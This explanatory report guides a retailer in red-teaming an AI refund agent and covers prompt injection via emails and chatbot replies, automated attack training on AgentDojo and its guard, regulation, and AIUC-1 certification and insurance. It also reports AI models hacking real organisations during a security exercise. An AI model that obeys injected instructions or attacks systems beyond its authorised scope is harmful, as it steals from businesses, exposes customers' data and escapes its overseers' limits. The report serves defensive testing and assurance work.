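| After an incident | The same failure and variations on it | Someone who didn't write the fix | A variation still works | The cause, the fix and the new test cases |

Before the retailer runs a test, it should write down which results would stop the deployment. If it waits until afterwards, a team with a launch date can easily explain away a bad result.

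### Choosing a model and finding the routes of attack

When the retailer compares models, it has to measure both how well they do the job and how well they resist attacks. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, ran the same kind of attack on agents built on small open models of several sizes. Attacks on the smallest agent succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but it completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks. A larger one completed 30.8% of its tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 41.8% of the time. Attacks on the smallest agent probably failed mainly because it could do very little, including what the attacker wanted.

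Testers then use threat modelling to decide where to aim their tests. In a trial by Google and Singapore's government, one agent tested the safety of other companies' chatbots, so it had to read whatever those chatbots wrote. The testers therefore tried a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies, and IMDA reports that the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when told to. The refund agent instead reads emails, courier pages and notes on earlier messages, so testers need separate attacks for each of these.

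City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal system of agents that answers staff questions about the business. The company identified data leakage as a key risk and had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether users could obtain information they had no right to see. Knovel paired each of seven user accounts with each of four areas of the business, which gave 28 combinations. It logged in to restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages. For example, a user with access only to property data might start with permitted questions and end up asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue.

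Knovel compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, because a leaked figure can look like a harmless guess until someone checks it against the real one. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. IMDA describes the method but leaves the findings to a separate report, so the case shows how to run such a test but not whether City Developments' boundaries held.

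The retailer can use the same approach for its shop staff. A grid with trainees, shop managers and head office staff on one side and orders, refunds and customer notes on the other would give testers nine combinations to try. Without the grid, they would probably try the obvious ones and forget to check, for example, whether a trainee can get the agent to summarise complaints from another shop.

### Learning from attacks that nearly work

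Most attack tests count only successes, but Zhu and Yang's August study also measures how far each failed attack got. It uses AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks that CAISI used. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker.

For each of the attacker's goals, the researchers listed the tool calls needed to achieve it, in order. If the list has *K* steps and the agent completes the first *M*, the attack scores *M*/*K*. An attack that gets the agent through three of four steps scores 0.75, even though the attacker gets nothing.

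A second model wrote ten versions of each of six standard attacks for every training case. The researchers ran them all and trained the second model to prefer the versions that got further, giving more weight to larger differences. They then tested the resulting attacks on 141 new combinations of task and goal.

| Attack method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Best fixed wording | 21.3% |
| Best rival automated method | 34.9% |
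| Method trained on partial progress | 41.8% |

These averages give each of the four kinds of task equal weight. The new method succeeded 77.1% of the time in workplace chat, which had 16 combinations, and 16.9% of the time in office work, which had 82. Weighting every combination equally lowers its average to about 29%. The target was also a small model that is easier to attack than the leading ones, so the retailer should use this study's method and ignore its success rates.

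An attack's partial progress can reveal a weakness that its success rate doesn't show. The simplest fixed attack never succeeded, but in workplace chat it got the agent an average of 24% of the way toward the attacker's goal. If an email persuades the refund agent to look up another customer's orders, but the agent stops just before sending them, a conventional test records a failed attack, though the team should still find out why the agent opened those orders.

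Zhu and Yang also used their most dangerous runs to build a defence. A separate model checks incoming text and proposed actions, using a summary of those runs to recognise attacks. With this guard in place, the success rate of their own attack fell from 41.8% to 0.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 54.0% to 52.7%. The guard's effect on ordinary tasks is less certain than these figures suggest, because elsewhere Zhu and Yang report a completion rate of 30.8% for the same agent without the guard.

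The zero is also limited evidence of the guard's strength, because the researchers tested the guard on new tasks but didn't retrain the attacker to get past it. Attacks written for this guard could do much better, as CAISI's did against the model they targeted.

After an adversarial evaluation, teams often fix what the testers found, run the same test again and report an improvement that may not extend to other attacks. Someone who knows what the repair was should also attack the repaired system with new methods. If a retailer adds a filter after poor test results, for example, the next testers should be able to see what it blocks and keep trying to get past it.

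### The refund agent's release decision

Suppose the retailer wants the agent to handle refunds for corporate customers, whose orders are worth up to 20,000 euros. These customers return goods in bulk without individual labels, so the payment software can't check for a scan. The first design also lets the agent pay these refunds in full without a manager's approval. In a test of the whole system, 6 of 300 attack emails (2%) result in a refund.

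The retailer expects 10 malicious emails a month. The expected monthly loss is the number of malicious emails, times the success rate, times the loss from each success:

| Option | Successful attacks a month | Loss from each | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the first design | 10 × 2% = 0.2 | 20,000 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Halve the success rate | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | 20,000 euros | 2,000 euros |
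| Leave the success rate alone and cap each refund at 200 euros | 10 × 2% = 0.2 | 200 euros | 40 euros |

Making the model twice as resistant might take months, while an engineer could add the cap in a day. The cap also makes errors in the estimates less costly. With 6 successes in 300 tries, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The expected loss would be 1,400 to 8,600 euros a month for the first design, but only 14 to 86 euros with the cap.

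Losses would also vary widely from month to month, so the average of 4,000 euros doesn't describe a typical month. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The retailer would lose nothing in most months and at least 20,000 euros roughly once every five or six months. Whoever approves the release should see both the average and this pattern, since a company that can afford to lose 4,000 euros every month may be unable to afford a loss of 20,000 euros or more in a single month.

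The 40-euro figure assumes that no fraudulent refund above 200 euros is paid. If larger requests go to a manager, this assumption holds only if the manager refuses the fraudulent ones. If the retailer's managers did about as well as the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and approved a quarter of fraudulent 20,000-euro refunds, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.25 × 20,000, or 1,000 euros a month. The release test therefore has to include the managers, for example by mixing well-made false claims in with the real ones they review.

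The estimate could also be wrong because it assumes ten emails a month, and one determined thief could send 500. At a 2% success rate, ten would succeed, costing 2,000 euros with the cap and 200,000 without it. The thief could also learn from the replies. If he found a story that worked half the time and used it on 100 orders, he would take 10,000 euros even with the cap.

A cap on each refund therefore isn't enough. If the payment software also stops all unapproved corporate refunds once they reach 1,000 euros in a day, and staff investigate within two days, the thief can take at most 2,000 euros, no matter how many emails he sends or how good they are. The testers should check that the daily limit works and that somebody responds when it stops payments, because the 2,000 euro maximum depends on both.

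The tighter design adds work for managers. If 60 genuine corporate refunds a month exceed 200 euros and a manager spends five minutes on each, that is five hours of work a month. That time costs much less than the expected loss of 4,000 euros.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

At the retailer, the chief operating officer accepts or refuses the residual risk. The head of the agent team shouldn't make this decision, because she wants the project to go ahead and won't have to repay the money. Sure's options are to approve the agent, restrict it, fix it first, reject it or continue monitoring it. The officer might approve the agent for corporate refunds of up to 200 euros, with the daily limit, for customers who have bought from the retailer for at least a year.

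Janssen recommends recording how good the evidence is for each assumption behind a decision. The retailer has tested the 2% success rate. Its figure of ten malicious emails a month is only an assertion, and nobody will know how many false claims its managers would approve until the testers send some. The record should also state what would reopen the decision, such as the payment limit stopping the agent on a single day.

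The officer needs an honest report to make a decision. According to Janssen, a red team isn't properly independent if it reports to the person promoting the project, or if management can narrow its scope or edit its findings. Managers may correct factual errors, but their response should be separate from the report. If they deny the testers access to something, the testers should report that as a finding.

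Expected loss is a reasonable guide when the retailer risks its own money, but a poor one when an attack could expose a customer's order history. The customer would bear the harm without having agreed to the risk, and money the retailer had set aside for a leak would not restore her privacy. For such harms, the retailer should remove the agent's access where it can, even if the expected loss looks small.

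### Rolling out in stages

Even a careful test differs from live use. Testers don't write quite like customers, the copied database is tidier than the real one, and the agent may recognise the test. IMDA therefore advises companies to expand an agent's use gradually, starting with experienced users, fewer tools or lower-risk systems.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did all three with its coding agents. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026, after extensive tests for manipulation, hallucination and compromised tool connections. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on systems that weren't critical and had limited access to data. The agents also couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol.

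During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way of connecting to approved tools, and red teamed these safeguards against external threats. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it. Developers in other agencies were to get access first, then outside vendors and contractors. GovTech would open the tool connections more slowly, giving its own developers access first and starting with the design program Figma.

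GovTech found problems that an attack test would probably have missed. Some network settings didn't work, developers found the required set-up too complicated, and people who approved actions had too many requests to read. GovTech responded by letting users run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where some commands no longer need approval. This reduces the burden on reviewers but relies on the sandbox to contain the agents, so the sandbox needs its own test. IMDA doesn't report the red-teaming results or the number of incidents, so we can't tell how much harm the phased approach prevented.

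The retailer could start by having the agent draft corporate refunds for staff to pay. Once staff had agreed with 300 drafts in a row, the retailer could let the agent pay small refunds to established customers, and later to everyone else. But if no thief writes in during the drafting stage, the retailer won't learn from it how the agent responds to thieves. Security staff should send some attacks to the live agent from a customer account that the retailer owns, so that any money the agent pays out returns to the retailer.

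### Testing again after changes and incidents

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review. These include technical changes, such as a new model or tool, changes in the business or the law, and a drop in the agent's performance. For instance, if the retailer starts selling jewellery, thieves have more to gain from exploiting the agent, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

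IMDA also suggests matching the review to the size of the change. Refining a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. This is sensible, but the prompt's instructions also defend against injected text, so deleting one sentence could make the agent much easier to attack. The retailer should run its saved attacks after every edit, however minor.

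Running 200 saved attacks automatically might cost the retailer 10 euros, while a week of work by outside specialists might cost 10,000. It therefore makes sense to run the saved attacks after every change and hire the specialists only for major releases and perhaps an annual check. An agent that only drafts meeting notes may never need the specialists.

Testing can also cost more than it saves. Once the caps have reduced the expected loss to 40 euros a month, halving the success rate saves only another 20 euros a month. A 10,000-euro test that achieved this would take almost 42 years to pay for itself. The retailer would do better to spend the money on checking that the caps work, since the 40-euro estimate depends on them.

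Tests at fixed intervals are worthwhile because a retailer that tests only after its own updates could miss two other changes. Attackers get better tools, which can break a model that had seemed immune, as Kurakin and colleagues found. The managers who read the approval requests also change jobs.

After an incident, testers should try more than the exact attack that worked. Once the payment software checks that a return belongs to the order, a tester should try the return number from the coat refund again, then a genuine number from the same customer's earlier order, and then one valid number for two refunds. Sure suggests replaying an action after changing one condition, such as the authority or the evidence behind it. The software should pay when the return matches the order and refuse when only that fact changes. Testing the matching case also catches a hurried fix that blocks honest customers.

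### What Singapore and the EU ask for

The rules differ in whom they address and in how directly they ask for adversarial evaluation:

| Source | Who has to act | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Tests before release, gradual rollout, then continued testing and monitoring | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Applies from December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring |
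| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | In force |

IMDA's advice is the closest to what the retailer needs. Before release, a company should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows procedures, asks for approval when it should, uses the right tools and copes with errors. It should repeat the tests, since an agent's behaviour varies, and examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. It should also test agents together if they will work together. IMDA sets no pass mark, so each company has to decide which results are good enough.

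Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't mention red teaming, but a provider would struggle to show that its hiring agent resists manipulation without testing it against such attacks.

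Article 55 does require adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models to identify and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to things like public health or safety. The company that trained the refund agent's model may have this duty, but the retailer would learn very little from its tests about false claims for returned coats. Neither article requires the retailer to test the refund agent itself.

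### Scope and permission

A realistic security test can harm outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises in an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the instructions didn't limit where the models could look, and a configuration error had left the machines connected to the live internet. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic initially identified three affected organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million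 transcripts to find four models*.

An instruction in a prompt is as weak a safeguard in a test as it is in live use, so the retailer's test copy should have no key to the real payment system. Someone should confirm before each test that the copy can't reach it.

Testers and the company they test can also disagree about what the testers were allowed to do. In October, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The agents then got in through business software from other companies and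 reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

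Both statements could be true, because Cathedral's reply is about how much data it opened and Anthropic's complaint is about how much of its activity Cathedral reported. A company needs a full list of a tester's activity because it otherwise can't tell the tester's traces from a real intruder's. The weakness is real regardless of the dispute. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post, said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Anthropic disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed them.

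Cathedral tested a company's systems rather than a deployed agent, but the retailer could easily end up in a similar dispute. If the retailer asks outside testers to "try to get money out of the refund agent", they might attack the payment company's servers, which the retailer can't give them permission to do. They might also open real customers' orders to prove that they can, and those customers would have good reason to object.

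Before the work starts, the retailer and the testers should agree in writing which systems and accounts the testers may attack, and on which dates. The agreement should specify what the testers must do if they reach personal data, such as stopping after one record, and require a complete log of their actions, including those of any agents they use. It should also name someone at the retailer who can halt the test at any hour. Attacks that involve the payment company or the courier also need that company's consent. If the courier refuses, the testers can build a copy of its tracking page and hide their instructions there.

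## What certification and insurance can show

The retailer can leave some of the checking to others. A supplier might offer a certificate from another organisation confirming that a product or company met certain requirements. It might also offer insurance that pays for some of an agent's mistakes. Before relying on either, the retailer needs to know what the certifier examined and what the insurer promised to pay for.

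Buyers often treat three kinds of checking as one:

| Kind of check | What the certifier examines | A question about the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a management system | How the company sets policies, assigns roles and corrects mistakes | Did someone assess the risk before raising the limit to 200 euros? | The agent pays for coats that never came back |
| Auditing controls | Whether particular safeguards exist and operate | Does the payment software hold refunds above 200 euros? | A thief obtains 150 euros |
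| Testing behaviour | What the agent does under attack or pressure | Do malicious emails obtain refunds? | An attack that nobody tried |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, which here means a company's policies, roles and routines for AI, not its software. The auditor assesses this management system, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

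The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the system, then checks how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

At the retailer, an auditor might read the refund agent's risk assessment, then ask the head of customer service how she decided to raise the limit and look for a record of the decision. The auditor wouldn't normally send the agent a malicious email. A company whose agent does badly in attack tests could therefore still earn the certificate, as long as the company had noticed the problem and was dealing with it properly. The certificate is still relevant to safety, because a company with working routines is more likely to fix its agent.

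Many software vendors also have a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a service company's general controls under the rules of the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents. A vendor can have a clean report even if nobody has tried prompt injection on its product.

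### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 combines an audit of controls with tests of a particular agent. Its publisher is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025 to offer insurance, audits and certification together, as Fortune (2025) reported. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the text of the standard's release of 15 July 2026. That release has 51 active requirements in six areas:

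| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data by task and user role |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name an approver for each important kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

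Some requirements, and some of the controls within them, are optional or apply only to agents with certain capabilities, such as speech. Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for the certified voice AI company ElevenLabs. The optional controls include human approval for sensitive tool calls, a way for users to pause or stop the agent, and logs that reveal tampering. An agent could therefore be certified without several of the safeguards the retailer relies on.

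OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has identified eight areas where AIUC-1 needs new or wider requirements, according to Evolve Security's *AIUC-1*. One is agent identity. The July release mentions a unique identity for each agent only as an optional control.

Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers have to cover:

- adversarial attacks, including prompt injection
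- harmful outputs
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs that the company has listed in its own risk assessment
- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model makes up
- tool calls that exceed the agent's authority

The certificate is valid for 12 months, and auditors check the controls again each year. AIUC may revise the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which release a vendor met.

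Auditors review evidence about the controls, while AIUC attacks the agent itself. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these reviews, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. The auditor then sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate (Sensiba, *AIUC-1 Certification Services*). The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November.

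### What counts as a pass

The July release sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attacks. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but this describes one company's assessment, not a general requirement. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. Even if every attack in a category failed, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 0.7% by the 3/*n* rule.

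The tests produce pass and fail rates for each category, according to Limebear. A buyer should ask for these rates and the threshold the testers applied. It should also ask how the agent performed in the first round of tests, because companies fix the weaknesses that testers find and then receive the certificate.

Certified companies include ElevenLabs, Ada and Intercom, which sells a customer service agent. One of the newest is BlackLine, which makes finance software and announced its certificate on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

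### From a certified product to a safe agent

Suppose the retailer moves its refund agent to a platform whose vendor has an AIUC-1 certificate. Someone in the purchasing department writes: "The product is certified, so our agent is safe." That conclusion depends on at least five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The certificate covers the product that the retailer uses | The vendor certified a different agent, such as its own help desk |
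| The retailer's configuration matches the one tested | The retailer wrote its own instructions and refund rules |
| The retailer has added no tools | It connected the payment software and the warehouse system |
| Nothing important has changed since the test | The vendor switched to a new model last week |
| The tests covered the retailer's main dangers | Nobody tried quoting another customer's return number |

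A conclusion that depends on all five assumptions is less certain than any one of them. If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five were true would be about 59% (0.9^5). For the refund agent, the second and third assumptions are false.

AIUC also rejects the purchasing department's inference, saying in its submission that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled its own system properly. Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform, for example, start with up to 75% of the requirements met, but they still have to meet the rest and certify their own agents. If all 51 requirements applied, at least 13 would remain. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent this way in four weeks, and Limebear reports that configuring the tests took less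 than two hours of engineering time.

The audit's scope is especially important to check because the vendor decides which agent to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

If the vendor changes the model the day after a quarterly test, customers could also use the new version for almost three months before outsiders test it. AIUC-1 requires a company to decide which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in test performance as an example. That threshold would be too loose for the retailer. An update that raised the share of wrong decisions from 1% to 3% would fall below it, because accuracy would drop by only two percentage points, but the agent would make 200 more mistakes in 10,000 emails.

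The choice of tests matters just as much. AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits, the records of tool calls, and a test in which outsiders attempt unauthorised actions. This evidence would be useful to the retailer, but it might not have prevented the 80-euro refund for the coat. The agent used an approved tool and stayed within its limit, and testers would have found the fault only if they had tried a return number from someone else's order.

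If the retailer had its own agent certified, outside testers would attack the configuration it actually uses every quarter, and the retailer could ask them to include false claims about returned goods. This certification would be much more useful to the retailer than the platform's certificate. The retailer would still have to retest the agent after making its own changes, and the chief operating officer would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

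The platform's certificate is still evidence that the vendor keeps each customer's data separate and has a plan for security breaches, so the retailer can focus its own tests on the refund rules and tools. The certificate would be more useful to a company that bought the certified agent ready-made and changed little about it.

### Whether AIUC can judge independently

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its testers come from outside the vendor but belong to the organisation that issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps clients close gaps before testing their agents, so it may judge repairs it recommended.

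Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The vendor also chooses its AIUC-1 auditor, so an auditor known for being strict could lose business to a more lenient one.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious argument because it marks a difference from rating agencies, which could collect their fees and lose nothing when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

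The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC earns commission, some of it contingent, on a partner insurer's business and doesn't carry the full risk itself. Contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are. Suppose AIUC earned 7,500 euros in commission on a policy and the insured agent then caused a loss of 1 million euros. The insurer would pay for the loss, while AIUC might lose some commission and the insurer's goodwill. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in this debate, because it sells security testing for AI.

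The incentive is also limited to losses a policy covers. If a certified company buys no insurance, AIUC pays no claim when the agent fails. If an agent leaks a customer's order history and she never finds out, there is no claim either. An insurer can also protect itself from a risky agent by charging more or capping what it pays, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell that the insurer had doubts.

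Insurance therefore gives AIUC some reason to test accurately, but it doesn't replace outside oversight. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 can already get such oversight through accreditation, in which a separate body checks that they are competent and impartial. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* names American, Dutch and British bodies that accredit BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also audits controls for AIUC-1, but Zeltser points out that no external body accredits that scheme.

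This could change. In October, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The AICPA has long set rules for auditors, but buyers should still ask who checks AIUC's attack tests. A common method would make these tests easier to check, and Advai (2025) reported that the international standards bodies had begun drafting one for AI red teaming.

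Accreditation would help a buyer trust the tester but wouldn't show how well the agent performed in tests. AIUC or its clients would have to publish the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), a public entry for a certified customer service agent, describes the scheme and gives a date of 22 July 2025. It doesn't include test results or list the agent's tools. A more useful entry would give the version tested, the number of attacks of each kind, how many succeeded and which problems remain.

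AIUC-1 may discourage this, because one of its requirements is that companies limit what they publish about their systems, including performance metrics. Withholding the wording of successful attacks is sensible, but publishing a success rate for each category would help buyers a great deal without helping attackers much. Gray Swan already publishes cheating rates for named models.

Wider use of the standard could leave buyers relying on a few certifiers or testing methods, which AIUC warns can create "correlated false confidence". If every customer service vendor passed the same tests, they could all share a weakness that those tests missed, and switching vendors would not protect a buyer from it.

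### What insurers cover and exclude

In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, covering its voice agents. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks and has backing from traditional insurers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). When AIUC launched, it claimed its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million, as Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported. AIUC designed this cover for AI companies that want to protect their business customers, so the retailer may not be able to claim on its vendor's policy itself.

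Some insurers are instead moving to exclude AI claims. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Two companies with similar-looking policies may therefore have quite different cover, depending on whether their insurers added a clause.

The wording matters even in a policy written for agents. Here is how one that covered only hallucinations and data leaks might apply to the retailer:

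| What the agent does | Would the policy pay? |
|---|---|
| Invents a 60-day return period that the retailer has to honour | Probably, if the insurer counts it as a hallucination |
| Sends a stranger another customer's order history | Probably, as a data leak |
| Pays 80 euros for the coat because the customer quoted someone else's return number | Probably not, because the agent neither invented nor leaked anything |
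| Obeys an instruction hidden in an email and pays a thief | Unclear, because the agent followed a real instruction from the wrong person |

The retailer should put cases like these to the insurer in writing before it buys a policy. It should also compare the policy with the losses it faces. The daily cap on corporate refunds limits a thief to about 2,000 euros, so a policy that pays only above 10,000 euros would never cover such a theft. Insurance makes more sense for a rare, large loss, such as a leak of every customer's order history.

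A policy is weak evidence that an agent is safe. It shows only that an insurer accepted the risk at a certain price and on certain conditions. Suppose the retailer pays 20,000 euros a year for a million euros of cover, and the insurer expects to spend 60% of the premium on claims. That is 12,000 euros a year, equivalent to a full payout about once in 83 years. This estimate would be reassuring if it were based on decades of claims, as it is in fire insurance. But agents have been insured for so short a time that the insurer has to rely heavily on test results and judgement, so the retailer learns little from the premium that it couldn't learn from the tests.

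### Whether certified agents cause less harm

There appears to be no published evidence that certified agents have fewer incidents or smaller losses than other agents. In its submission, AIUC argues at length for independent assurance but gives no figures on incidents or losses.

Certification may still reduce harm. If outside testers find a way to steal refunds and the vendor closes it, that has plausibly prevented some losses. But a vendor's report of no incidents since certification would prove very little about whether certification helped. If 2% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year, 98% of them would also go the year without one.

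If certification cut the rate from 2% to 1% a year, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups would also need to do similar work, since a refund agent has more opportunities to lose money than one that summarises meetings.

Even then, the certified group might have fewer incidents simply because more careful companies volunteer for certification. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting only companies that want the certificate and choosing at random which of them go first. The companies still waiting would then provide a fair comparison.

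Near misses could provide evidence sooner than losses because they are more common. AIUC recommends that financial institutions use a common classification for incidents and near misses that includes the cause, the consequences and the control that limited the damage. If insurers collected the same details from certified and uncertified clients, they could see whether certified agents attempt fewer wrong payments or the payment software stops more of them.
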